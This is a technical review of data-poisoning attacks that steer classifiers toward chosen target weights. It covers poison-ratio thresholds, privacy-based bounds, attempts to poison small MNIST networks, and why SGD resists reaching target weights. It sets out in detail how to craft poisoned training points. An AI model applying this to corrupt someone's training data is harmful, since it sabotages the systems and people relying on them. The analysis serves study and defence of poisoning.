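This connects directly to Theorem 2. If the rival is a copy of the target with every weight shrunk by a small fraction h, the target's average clean deficit against it is about h × (w·g), and one poisoned point can make up at most about 0.2785h. The ratio of these two amounts is τ. The shrunken copy is therefore the rival that determines how much poisoned data is needed for logistic regression without a weight penalty or limits on the features. Using this copy also avoids the difficult search that kept Suya and colleagues from computing their bound for this model, because the largest loss difference now depends on a single number, s.

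### Making the same errors with less poison

Consider a model with one weight w and clean points that all have label times feature equal to 1. Any positive w classifies every clean point correctly, and any negative w misclassifies them all. The clean gradient is −1/(1 + exp(w)).

For the target w = −1, the clean gradient is about −0.731, so w·g is 0.731 and

τ = 0.731 / 0.2785 ≈ 2.6.

To reach the first target, the attacker needs about 2.6 poisoned points for every clean one. For the second target, w = −0.1, the clean gradient is about −0.525, so w·g is only 0.0525 and τ is about 0.19. Both targets make the same errors, but the second gives the wrong answer a probability of 52%, compared with 73% for the first.

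The target that needs less poisoned data requires more extreme poison. The best margin is still 1.28, so the label times the feature must be 1.28/(−0.1), or about −12.8. At that point the poisoned gradient is about 2.785, and multiplying it by 0.1885 gives about 0.525, which cancels the clean gradient of −0.525.

Suppose every input must stay within [−1, 1], as a pixel value might. The strongest permitted poison for w = −0.1 is then a clean point with its label flipped, so that label times feature equals −1. Its gradient is 1/(1 + exp(0.1)), about 0.475, so the attacker needs a ratio of 0.525/0.475, or about 1.1. For negative targets down to about −1.28, the required ratio under this limit is exp(|w|), which is above 1. For targets below that, poison with the best margin of 1.28 fits within the range, so the limit makes no difference and the required ratio is τ, which is above 3.5 for these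 targets.

| Target w | Permitted inputs | Smallest ratio ε | Label × feature of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Any | 2.63 | −1.28 |
| −0.1 | Any | 0.19 | −12.8 |
| −0.01 | Any | 0.018 | −128 |
| −1 | [−1, 1] | 2.72 | −1 |
| −0.1 | [−1, 1] | 1.11 | −1 |

Failing to meet the threshold for one target is therefore poor evidence of how much harm an attacker can do. With unrestricted inputs and a ratio of 0.1, the attacker cannot produce the weight −0.1 but can produce a weight of about −0.054, which misclassifies the same points. This attacker can make the model misclassify every clean point with any amount of poison, however small, if inputs are unrestricted, but needs more poisoned points than clean ones to make it misclassify any if inputs are confined to [−1, 1].

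Lu and colleagues trace the effect to a mismatch between training and testing. Predictions depend only on the sign of w·x, which stays the same when the weights shrink, whereas the training loss also depends on confidence. In their example, ordinary logistic regression learns weights w₀ from three clean points. The target 2w₀ needs poison equal to about two-thirds of the clean data, w₀ needs none, and ½w₀ needs an arbitrarily small amount.

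An attacker who wants a particular prediction, such as a loan applicant who wants approval, has no reason to insist on particular weights. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* defines robustness as the smallest number of training labels that an attacker must change before a classifier of the given type assigns one test point the desired class. This minimum allows any weights that produce that class, so it is not comparable with τ.

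### More classes and more layers

With c classes, a linear model computes one score per class, and the balance condition becomes a c × c table of equations. Lu and colleagues add up the diagonal of that table, which again leaves one number per point. For the usual cross-entropy loss, a poisoned point can contribute at best −W((c−1)/e), so the threshold is

τ(c) = max((w·g) / W((c−1)/e), 0),

where w·g now multiplies all the weights by their clean gradients and adds up the products. Two classes give back 0.2785. The divisor is about 1.10 for ten classes and 3.15 for 200. More classes allow a poisoned point to have a larger margin over each wrong class while the model remains unsure of the right one, so the point keeps a stronger gradient.

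With more than two classes, exceeding τ(c) no longer guarantees success. Adding up the diagonal discards most of the equations, so poison that satisfies the sum may still violate individual equations.

Lu and colleagues report thresholds for all their image classifiers using the two-class constant τ(2) instead of τ(c), because they found τ(2) more indicative of how their attack performed. The table shows their figures next to the values from the proved formula. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200.

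| Target model | Reported τ(2) | Proved minimum τ(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 0.29 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 2.48 | 0.63 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 0.10 |

For values of ε between the two columns, the theory does not settle whether an attack can reproduce the target. If an attack with ε = 0.5 fails to reproduce the ResNet-18 target, the proved minimum does not explain the failure, and another poisoned set of the same size might succeed.

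The formula extends to deep networks because the last layer of a typical classifier is a linear model applied to features that the earlier layers compute from the image. If the whole network is stationary, the gradient of the last layer is zero, so the last layer must satisfy the condition for a linear model. A ratio below τ(c) therefore rules out the target as a stationary point.

The converse fails because the same poison must also cancel the clean gradient in every earlier layer, which the threshold ignores. The attacker also chooses images rather than features, and there may be no image that produces the required features. Suppose the feature in the one-weight example came from a tanh neuron, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. The target w = −0.1 would then need a ratio above 1.1 instead of 0.19, even if the attacker could feed the network inputs of any size. Limits on pixel values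 further restrict which features the attacker can produce.

The number of distinct poisoned points also matters. Each point contributes a last-layer gradient whose rows are all multiples of the same row, so cancelling a clean gradient with r independent rows (rank r) takes at least r distinct points. For ten classes, r is at most nine, so this requirement is mild for the last layer alone. Lu and colleagues note that other ways of reducing the equations to one number could give a stricter threshold, which would still be necessary but not sufficient.

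In the doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, which includes the 2023 work, Lu (2025) describes the theory as determining the minimum amount of poisoned data needed to achieve given parameters. That is accurate for logistic regression with two classes and unrestricted features. For a deep network, the theory gives only a lower bound on the minimum, and there may be no amount that is enough. Even when poison makes the weights stationary, they may be at a saddle point or in a valley that the victim's training never enters.

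### Using the threshold to predict difficulty

In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use τ to predict which attacks on a single test image will be hard. Their attacker slightly changes 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images so that a ResNet-18 will give one test image a chosen wrong label. To get target weights without running the attack, they start from a clean network, take one gradient step just large enough to produce the wrong label, and compute τ for the resulting weights. Computing τ for all nine wrong labels of an image takes about 30 seconds, whereas their attack experiments, which train models from scratch, took up to 1 hour 40 minutes.

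In eight of the ten true classes, the wrong label that attacks achieved least often had a higher average τ than the one they achieved most often. For ship images, the hardest label had a 67% success rate and an average τ of 0.0034, while the easiest had a 93% success rate and an average of 0.0023. The order was reversed for dogs and horses. In every group, the spread of τ across images was larger than its average, so the average is a poor estimate of τ for any one image.

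Xu and colleagues call τ a lower bound on the poison budget, but it applies only to the weights from that one gradient step, and an attack can produce the same wrong label with other weights. Their attacker also alters existing images, whereas the theorem assumes the clean set stays intact. The results support τ as a rough guide to relative difficulty but do not establish how much poison an attack on a given image needs.

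### Learners that add noise

A victim can also limit the effect of poisoned data by training with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single training example has much influence on the result. Changing one example can multiply the probability of any set of final models by at most exp(ρ), so changing k examples can multiply it by at most exp(kρ). Here ρ is the privacy parameter, which is usually written ε but is renamed to avoid confusion with the poisoning ratio.

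Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turn this into a bound on poisoning. Let the attacker's cost be half the squared distance between the learned weights and the target, and let J be its average over the learner's noise. The attacker knows everything except the noise and may change, add or delete up to k examples. Then

J(poisoned data) ≥ exp(−kρ) × J(clean data).

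The proof applies the privacy guarantee to the event that the cost exceeds some level a. Poisoning can shrink the probability of that event by at most a factor of exp(kρ). Adding up these probabilities over all levels a gives the average cost, so it too can shrink by at most that factor.

To cut the average cost by a factor of r, the attacker must change at least ln(r)/ρ examples. With ρ = 0.1, cutting it to a hundredth takes at least 47 changes. This minimum does not depend on the size of the training set, so it is 4.7% of 1,000 examples but only 0.0047% of a million. By contrast, τ is a ratio, so the number of poisoned points it requires grows with the clean set. The privacy bound therefore protects mainly against an attacker who controls only a few examples, but it applies to any target and any learner with the privacy guarantee, convex or not.

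A common relaxation of differential privacy allows the guarantee to fail by a small additional probability. Ma and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this version, which holds only if the cost has an upper limit. This bound falls to zero after a finite number of changes, whereas the strict version always keeps the average cost above zero. Suya and colleagues add that the protection exists only if the victim trains privately, which makes the model less useful.

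In one experiment, Ma and colleagues attacked a private logistic regression with ρ = 0.1, trained on 317 points with two features. The target weights were (2.6, 0). Changing ten points left an average cost of 3.43, and changing all 317 lowered it to 1.20. The theorem guarantees almost nothing when all 317 points are changed, because exp(−31.7) is practically zero. At least part of the remaining cost comes from the noise that the learner adds. The private learner had an average cost of 2.12 even on the data from which ordinary logistic regression had learned the target weights.

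## What happened when the loss-based attack was tried on deep networks?

The proof that the loss-difference attack converges needs a convex loss, so it does not apply to deep networks. Suya and colleagues tried the attack on networks anyway, hoping that adding the best single point in each round might still work, and called the results preliminary. In the published version of the paper, they mention the trials in one sentence, say they ran them "for curiosity", and leave the results to an appendix.

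### The first attempts

Suya and colleagues attacked a three-layer perceptron, a small network in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The victim was trained on MNIST 1–7 with the cross-entropy loss, and the attacker wanted it to classify 1s as 7s. They scored each attack by the victim's accuracy on test images of 1s.

The experiments compared the loss-based attack with label flipping, because the attacks on deep networks that had public code at the time all targeted a single test image. The label-flipping method comes from *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). The attacker samples examples from the group under attack, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set.

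On linear models, label flipping works fairly well against small groups. Suya and colleagues ran their own attack on three groups in the Adult data until accuracy on each group reached zero. Label flipping with the same number of points left accuracy between 2.8% and 31.4%. They also found that label flipping gets weaker as the group gets larger. The 1s make up about half of MNIST 1–7, so label flipping was a weak baseline in the network test.

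Neither attack worked when applied directly. Suya and colleagues ran label flipping four times per setting at a poisoning ratio of 0.5. Even with the same initial weights and batch size, the runs produced "wildly varying error rates", apparently because the order of the batches differed. Varying only the batch size or only the initial weights also changed the results a great deal.

That ratio may exaggerate the instability. In their other label-flipping tests, Suya and colleagues added the mislabelled copies and kept the originals. If they did the same here, the training set at a ratio of 0.5 had nearly as many 1s labelled 7 as 1s labelled 1. When the same image appears once with each label, the cross-entropy loss is lowest if the network gives each label a probability of 50%. A small difference between two runs could then change the predicted label for much of the class.

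### Removing the randomness

Suya and colleagues next removed the sources of variation. They computed every training step from the whole dataset, so there was no batch order to vary. They trained the target network this way on data that included flipped labels, and started every retraining during the attack from the same initial weights as the target. When they used different initial weights in each round, the results were unstable.

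These are large concessions. The convex version of the attack allows the victim to shuffle the data in any order. Here the victim trained with gradient descent on the full dataset instead of SGD, and the attacker knew the exact initial weights.

The target was also reachable, because training from these initial weights on the clean data plus the flipped images had produced it. An attacker who added the same flipped images would have reproduced the target. If the attack failed with a budget of at least that many images, the reason could not be that the target was unreachable.

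The loss-based attack failed. The largest loss difference the attacker could find dropped sharply in the first few rounds and then seemed to converge. But accuracy on the 1s fell by less than 2%, even at a poisoning ratio of 0.55, which means more than a third of the training set was poison. On the same images, slightly more than half as much poison had cut the accuracy of logistic regression by 12 percentage points.

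Suya and colleagues write that they do not understand the cause. They speculate about a disconnect between the attacker's objective and the loss function.

A short calculation narrows down what could have happened. The cross-entropy loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the stated label. If no image and label have a loss difference above δ, then for every image and label

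p(victim) ≥ exp(−δ) × p(target).

Suya and colleagues used a stopping threshold of δ = 0.1 for linear models on these data. At that threshold, if the target classifies an image of a 1 as a 7 with 90% probability, the victim must give "7" a probability of at least 81%, so it misclassifies the image too. A victim that still classifies nearly all the 1s correctly therefore can't be within δ of a target that confidently misclassifies them.

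So perhaps the loss difference levelled off well above zero. Or perhaps the search missed the images on which the two networks disagreed most, which could easily happen because a network's loss difference can have many local peaks. The target may also have misread the 1s only narrowly, say with a probability of 51% for "7". A victim with almost the same probabilities could then have classified them correctly. That would fit the authors' guess about a disconnect, although a victim so close to the borderline would probably have shown larger swings in accuracy. The appendix does not report the target's confidence, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

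### Choosing only from mislabelled images

The repair restricted the attacker to real images of the attacked class with the wrong label, where before it could invent images. Suya and colleagues split the data into two equal halves with the same mix of digits. One half became the clean training set and the other supplied the candidates for poisoning. In each round, the attacker still added the point with the largest loss difference.

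The description of the candidates contradicts itself. The attack is meant to make the network read 1s as 7s, and the stated rule is to mislabel images from the attacked class, which gives 1s labelled 7. But the appendix describes the candidates as 7s labelled 1, which would teach the network to misread 7s instead. The write-up most likely swaps the two digits, so this account assumes 1s labelled 7.

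The attack worked with this restriction. The largest loss difference and the straight-line distance between the victim's weights and the target's both fell smoothly to zero. The attack also beat label flipping by a wide margin, and results were consistent across several random seeds. Adding up to ten copies of a point per round worked about as well as adding one and cut the running time by nearly 90%.

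In this setting, the attacker chose a network's weights in advance and added data that made training return exactly those weights. A distance of zero between the trained and chosen weights is the strictest kind of success, and it shows that poisoning can sometimes steer a non-convex model to chosen weights.

The restricted attack's success is much weaker evidence for the low-loss proxy. In the convex theory, a wider choice of points can only help the attacker, because the best point in a larger set has at least as large a loss difference. On the network, the unrestricted attacker could pick any mislabelled 1, since every real image is a valid input, but still chose points that did almost no harm. Either these points had a larger loss difference than the useful ones, or the search missed the useful ones. The loss difference became a good guide only after Suya and colleagues limited the candidates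 to images that push the network toward the desired error anyway.

The candidates also closely resembled the data behind the target. The target had been trained on mislabelled images of the attacked class, from the same initial weights and with the same full-batch training, so the repaired attack had to rediscover roughly how the target was made. An attacker who gets target weights another way, such as by overwriting the weights of a clean model, has no such training process to work from.

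The comparison with label flipping suggests that the loss difference is useful for ranking candidate images. Both attacks added mislabelled images of the same class, and choosing them by loss difference did better than choosing at random. However, the target model may have contributed little to that ranking. If it classifies most 1s as 7s with similar confidence, its loss is about the same on every candidate, and the largest loss differences occur on the images where the current model's loss is highest. An attacker could find those images without a target model. Suya and colleagues did not test choosing images by the current model's loss alone.

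The comparison may also have been uneven. The repaired attack drew its images from a half of the data that the victim was never trained on with correct labels. The appendix doesn't specify whether the label-flipping attack drew from the same half. If it flipped images from the training half instead, the victim was also trained on a correctly labelled copy of each one, which would counteract the flipped label.

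### Unknown initial weights and convolutional networks

Suya and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the victim's initial weights, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. The attack became less effective and its results varied widely between seeds, though it still consistently beat label flipping. They attribute the variation to the initial weights, some of which already make the model prone to errors on the attacked class, so those victims need less poison.

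The error bars show the standard error, which describes the uncertainty in an average. With ten seeds, the typical spread between individual runs is about three times as large (the square root of ten). The spread is more relevant here because an attacker gets only one run of the victim's training.

This test measured harm to the attacked class, so it does not show whether victims with other initial weights ended near the target. Suya and colleagues relaxed only the assumption about initial weights. They did not report testing the repaired attack against a victim who trains on shuffled batches, as people ordinarily do.

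Suya and colleagues also tried the repaired attack on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and are a standard choice for image recognition. They report in a footnote that performance was unstable, with erratic accuracy curves "despite the smooth loss convergence". This is a second case in which the loss difference behaved as the attacker hoped but the accuracy did not, this time with the candidates already limited to mislabelled images. They left the problem to future work.

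The evidence covers only one small perceptron, which the attack could poison under special conditions, and an unspecified set of convolutional networks, which it could not poison reliably. The only dataset has two digits that even a linear model separates with 99% accuracy. The failures are informative because the setting favoured the attacker so strongly, but they don't show how often the method would fail on other networks, and nobody has established why it failed on these.

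### Label flipping as a source of targets

A model-targeted attack also needs target weights that do harm, and these usually come from a model trained on flipped labels. In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested whether this method produces harmful networks. They used all ten MNIST digits and a poisoning ratio of 1, meaning one mislabelled point for every clean one. Accuracy fell by only 0.1% for a three-layer network and 0.07% for a convolutional network.

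An attacker who targeted these networks and matched their weights exactly would achieve almost nothing. Lu and colleagues conclude that target weights of this kind do not work for neural networks. They also object more generally that even a harmful target may not be the best use of the attacker's budget.

The result seems to conflict with the experiment on 1s and 7s, where flipped labels could do serious damage in some runs. The distribution of wrong labels probably explains much of the difference. Suppose each image of a 3 appears once with its correct label and once with a wrong label picked at random. Half the labels are then "3", and each of the nine wrong labels makes up about an eighteenth of the total. A network that learns these proportions still gives the right label about nine times the probability of any wrong one. With two digits there is only one possible wrong label, so the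 same amount of poison produces a tie.

Lu and colleagues do not say how they assigned the wrong labels in this test. In their main comparison, they gave each digit one fixed wrong label, which at a ratio of 1 should also produce a near tie. The tiny drops make more sense if the labels here were random, and they link the result to earlier work on networks trained with massive label noise. So the finding is good evidence against scattered label flips as a source of targets, but weaker evidence against flips that give each class one fixed wrong label.

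Harmful weights exist for these networks. Lu and colleagues (2023) report that directly overwriting the weights of a three-layer MNIST network cut its accuracy from 98% to 31%, with the change limited to the size of the original weights. They used weights corrupted this way as their targets, instead of weights produced by label flipping.

### Older attacks on larger networks

In 2022, Lu and colleagues also ran several older attacks against both linear models and networks. Each attack added poison equal to 3% of the clean MNIST data, and the victim then trained from scratch. The table gives the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points. A negative number means the poisoned model was more accurate than the clean one.

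| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.52 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Min-max | 2.55 | −0.03 | −0.42 |
| Min-max with a loss cap at the target | 2.79 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| TGDA, Lu and colleagues' own attack | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

The test set has 10,000 images, so a drop of 0.01 points in accuracy corresponds to one image. Most of the drops for older attacks on networks are too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs, and Lu and colleagues report repeated runs only for their own attack. The contrast with logistic regression is still clear, since every attack in the table lowered that model's accuracy by at least 1.5 points.

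The capped min-max attack is a second test of the low-loss proxy, because it uses only points with a low loss at the target. It tied for the most damage to logistic regression but did very little to either network. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the attack's reliance on convexity. The target, which the attack normally takes from label flipping, could also be the cause, since a network that reached a harmless target exactly would show equally little damage. The table reports accuracy and not distance from the target, so it doesn't show whether the networks missed the target or reached a harmless one.

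The back-gradient attack estimates how a poisoned point affects the trained model by following gradients back through a number of training steps, without using target weights. Its inventors found it effective on a training set of 1,000 MNIST images, but it had much less effect on the full set. In a separate test on MNIST 1–7, Lu and colleagues held the poisoning ratio at 3% and found that the attack weakened as the training set grew. Success on a small sample may therefore not carry over to a full dataset.

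Long running times limit what anyone can learn from these methods. When generating the poison one point at a time, the capped min-max attack took 246 hours on the convolutional network, and the back-gradient attack took 2,153 hours, or about 90 days. Because it took so long, Lu and colleagues didn't run the back-gradient attack on CIFAR-10. Label flipping, which takes almost no computation, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.45 points for a convolutional network and 0.16 points for a ResNet-18, a deeper network.

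TGDA, which accounts for how the victim's training will respond to the poison, did more damage to both networks than any of the older attacks. Poisoning at this budget can therefore damage networks, and the older attacks' weakness is partly due to the attacks themselves. But TGDA has no target weights, so its results aren't evidence that an attacker can choose which network training produces.

Lu and colleagues classed the loss-difference attack as applicable only to convex models and did not include it in these experiments. Their results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the trials on 1s and 7s.

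### Few later trials

Nobody seems to have published a replication or a larger version of Suya and colleagues' network experiment. Suya's *Research Statement* describes two follow-up projects on other questions, one on why some groups are easier to attack than others and one on which datasets make linear models hard to poison. The abstract of Suya's 2023 dissertation, *On the Limits of Data Poisoning Attacks*, covers the same topics and mentions no further test on deep networks.

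*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that the success of strong attacks on a group correlates closely with the loss difference between the clean model and a target model that misclassifies the group. Groups with a larger difference are harder to attack. The loss difference is therefore useful for predicting how hard a group is to attack, which is a different task from choosing poison for a network.

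Other researchers have used objective-driven attacks for similar goals. *Towards Class Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Zhao and Lao, 2022) made networks misclassify images from one "victim" class while keeping their accuracy on the other classes. *Fragile Giants* (2024) studies label-flipping attacks on subpopulations and defines an attack by its effect on the subpopulation.

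## Why does SGD not go to a target with low loss?

Each SGD step depends only on the gradient at the current weights, so a target can have the lowest possible loss without affecting where training goes. Several obstacles can keep a run from reaching the target. Some only stop the victim from ending at exactly the target weights, which hardly matters to an attacker who wants to do harm. Others also stop the victim from behaving like the target.

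### Many weights fit the same data

Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its loss is half the squared error. The only clean point is x = (1, 0) with y = 1. The gradient of the loss on this point is (w₁ − 1, 0), so w₂ never changes, and training that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 0).

Suppose the target is (1, 5). It fits the clean point exactly, as does every pair of weights that begins with 1. Training on that point never changes the second weight, so it reaches the target only if that weight starts at 5. An attacker who checked only the loss at the target would miss this and conclude that no poison was needed. Adding the point x = (2, 0) with y = 2 would not help. Its loss at the target is also zero, but training on it does not change the second weight either. Adding x = (0, 1) with y = 5 works, because the target is then the only pair of weights with zero loss, and training reaches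 it from any start.

With the squared loss, gradient descent on a linear model ends at the zero-loss weights closest to the start. This is a simple case of implicit bias, the tendency of a training method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. A run that started at (0, 5) would have ended at the target without any poison. A penalty on large weights breaks the tie between zero-loss solutions, but the new minimum is close to the wrong one. The penalty shrinks the second weight to zero from any start unless some data point's loss rises as that weight shrinks.

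The trained weights (1, 0) and the target weights (1, 5) give the same predictions when x₂ is zero, but at x = (0, 1) they predict 0 and 5. So this obstacle can keep SGD from matching the target's behaviour as well as its weights. The loss difference would reveal the problem here, but an absolute score would not. At x = (0, 1) with y = 5, the trained model has a loss of 12.5 and the target has a loss of 0.

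### What the starting weights rule out

In the linear example, one extra data point was enough to reach the target. For some targets, no data will do. Consider a network with two weights in a row, f(x) = abx, and clean data on the line y = x. With inputs of size 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Write r for the error ab − 1. The gradient is (rb, ra), so under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

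da/dt = −rb and db/dt = −ra.

The difference a² − b² therefore changes at the rate 2a(−rb) − 2b(−ra) = 0. It keeps whatever value it had at the start.

A run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) has a² − b² = 0, so the two weights stay equal and training ends at (1, 1). The weights (2, 0.5) compute the same function and also have zero loss, but their a² − b² is 3.75. Poisoning the data can't make this run reach them, because the loss still depends on the weights only through the product ab. Poisoning changes the value of r, but the two terms cancel for any r.

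*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves a general version for networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU or linear neurons. For each hidden neuron, gradient flow preserves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights, whatever the training set and differentiable loss. This is because multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor doesn't change the network's function. The loss is flat along this rescaling, so the gradient has no component in that direction. For convolutional networks, the paper proves a weaker law that compares whole layers.

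The starting weights of a network with 1,000 hidden neurons thus fix 1,000 numbers that gradient flow can't change. A target that an attacker makes by overwriting weights will almost always have different values for these numbers, so gradient flow can't reach it, however much poison the attacker adds.

The attacker can usually get around this by choosing another copy of the target. Let A be the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights and B the sum of its squared outgoing weights. If both are positive, rescaling by c changes A − B to c²A − B/c², which takes every real value exactly once as c increases from zero. In a network with one hidden layer, the attacker can therefore rescale each neuron so that its A − B matches the value at the victim's starting weights. For example, rescaling (2, 0.5) with c = ½ gives (1, 1), which training from (0.1, 0.1) does reach.

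Matching these values doesn't always make the behaviour reachable. Suppose every training point lies on the line y = −x. The weights (−1, 1) fit these data and have a² − b² = 0, the same value as at the starting weights (0.1, 0.1). But from that start the two weights stay equal, so their product can't become negative, and training stops at (0, 0), where the network always outputs zero. This failure happens only if the two weights start exactly equal. From (0.1, 0.11), b² − a² stays at 0.0021, so the second weight can't fall below about 0.046. The first weight then passes through zero, and training ends near (−1, 1).

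### Finite steps and weight decay

Real training takes steps of finite size, which loosens the law. With a learning rate α, the new weights are a − αrb and b − αra. Squaring both and subtracting gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − α²r²) × old (a² − b²),

an identity that Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, uses to study how gradient descent balances the two weights. With α = 0.1 and r near −1, as at the start of training, one step shrinks the imbalance by 1%.

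If the weights start balanced, they stay exactly balanced, because each step only multiplies the imbalance, which is zero, by some factor. This is also true of SGD, since the loss on every batch depends on the weights only through ab. So no dataset, batch order or learning rate can take this network from (0.1, 0.1) to (2, 0.5). If the weights start unbalanced, steps with |αr| below √2 move them toward balance and larger steps move them away from it. An attacker might force these larger steps with extreme data points, but that could also make training diverge.

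In larger networks, the size of the effect depends on the learning rate. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) finds that the total drift in ReLU networks grows roughly as the learning rate raised to a power between 1.1 and 1.6. It is a single-author preprint with small experiments. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) examines learning rates so large that training oscillates. In the two-weight network, the oscillations reduce the imbalance, but they can die out before it reaches zero.

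Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, breaks the law more strongly. If λ is the strength of the decay, gradient flow gains the terms −λa and −λb, and the imbalance shrinks as exp(−2λt). With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, both ordinary settings, the imbalance falls to less than 1% of its starting value after 50,000 steps. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives equations for how weight decay and finite steps change quantities like this imbalance, and the equations closely matched the training of VGG-16, a large image network.

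This loosening doesn't help an attacker who wants (2, 0.5). With weight decay, those weights are stationary only if the slope of the data loss with respect to ab equals −4λ for the first weight and −λ/4 for the second, and it can't equal both. So (2, 0.5) is not poisoning reachable at any budget under weight decay, while a balanced copy of the same function can be.

### Stationary points that repel

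A zero gradient is not enough, because the point may be a saddle. For example, the loss ½(ab − 1)² has zero gradient at (a, b) = (0, 0), but its value there is ½, which is not the minimum. Close to (0, 0), the loss is approximately ½ − ab, so it falls if the two weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they move with opposite signs.

Gradient flow ends at the saddle if it starts exactly on the line a = −b, for instance at (0.1, −0.1). If it starts at (0.1, −0.099) instead, it escapes the saddle and ends close to (1, 1). A random start almost never lies exactly on that line.

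In this network, (0, 0) is stationary for every dataset, so it is poisoning reachable with no poison, but making it attract training does require poison. If the attacker adds one point with y = −x for every clean point, the average loss becomes ½(ab)² + ½, which is lowest when ab = 0. Training from (0.1, 0.1) then moves toward (0, 0). The gradient at (0, 0) is zero with or without the added points, so an attacker who checked only for a zero gradient would miss the difference.

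Some saddles, called non-strict, are harder to escape. At a strict saddle, such as (0, 0) with the clean data, the loss curves downward in at least one direction. At a non-strict saddle, the loss is flat or curves upward in every direction, to second order. *When Both Layers Learn* (Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi, 2026) finds infinitely many non-strict saddles for a network with two ReLU neurons that has to learn a linear function. At each of them, the network gives the right output for half of the inputs and zero for the rest.

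Whether gradient descent stalls at one of these saddles depends on the starting weights. Tinaz and colleagues prove that small random starting weights lead to the best solution with high probability if the two outgoing weights have opposite signs. When the signs were random, runs got stuck only when the two signs matched, which happens half the time. With more neurons, all the signs are much less likely to match, and runs typically succeeded. A saddle can therefore stop a run, but an attacker who wants to use one needs some control over the starting weights.

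SGD can move away from even a minimum if its steps are too large. Near the curve ab = 1, one step multiplies a small error r by about 1 − α(a² + b²). At (2, 0.5), a² + b² is 4.25, so errors grow if the learning rate exceeds 2/4.25, or about 0.47. At (1, 1) the limit is 1. A victim who trains with a learning rate of 0.6 can therefore settle at (1, 1) but not at (2, 0.5), even after starting right beside it. This learning rate rules out the target weights but still allows the target behaviour, because the more balanced weights (1, 1) compute the same function and are stable.

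### Bad minima that SGD rarely finds

The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting weights from which training leads to it. A target may be a stable minimum and still have a basin so small that random starting weights almost never fall inside it.

*Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) shows how much the starting weights can matter when the training data stay the same. Liu et al. copied the training images, blanked out some pixels in the copies, gave each copy a random label and trained a network to fit them. They then started ordinary training on the correctly labelled images from that network's weights. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training accuracy was essentially 100% in every case.

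| Training on the correct labels | Random start | Start that fits random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Plain SGD can thus end at either of two networks that both fit the data but differ by 29 percentage points in test accuracy. Choosing another copy of the weights wouldn't remove this difference, because the two networks behave differently. An attacker who controls only the data can't choose the bad start. Even from that start, the victim reached a good network when training included ordinary additions such as augmentation (training on cropped and flipped versions of each image).

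In the linear example, distance from the starting point determined where SGD ended up, but distance doesn't explain these results. SGD went from the original random start to the good network, although the bad one was no farther away. Relative to the size of the final weights, the good network was 0.95 from the start and the bad one was 0.88.

Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, searched for bad minima by minimising the usual training loss plus a term that rewarded wrong answers on extra images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, this produced a ResNet-18 with 100% training accuracy and 28.2% test accuracy. Ordinary training from the same initial weights gave 97.1% test accuracy. In a smaller two-class problem, they found bad minima close to every point they checked along SGD's path.

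They explained this by volume. Around each minimum they measured the region where the loss stays below 0.1, and on SVHN the regions around good minima were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around bad ones. Differences this large arise easily in high dimensions, because volume grows as the radius raised to the number of weights. The ResNet-18 they used on CIFAR-10 has 269,722 weights, so shrinking the radius by 10% in every direction reduces the volume by about 12,000 orders of magnitude.

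Huang and colleagues call these regions basins, but they are not basins of attraction. The size of a low-loss region doesn't by itself give the chance that SGD ends there, because SGD doesn't sample weights at random and can move a long way from a start with high loss.

### Does volume explain what SGD prefers?

Later researchers turned the idea into the volume hypothesis, which holds that SGD finds networks that generalise well because such networks fill most of the space of weights that fit the data. If so, picking weights at random until they fit should work about as well as SGD. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* on small networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many weight settings fit the training set and what test accuracy is most common among them.

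For the basic network on MNIST, the most common test accuracy was 28.5% with 30 training images, compared with 58.7% for gradient descent. With 600 images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also shrank in most of the other comparisons. Volume therefore did not fully explain which networks gradient training found, but the unexplained part mattered less as the data narrowed down the possible networks. How far this carries over to ordinary networks with continuous weights and far more data is uncertain.

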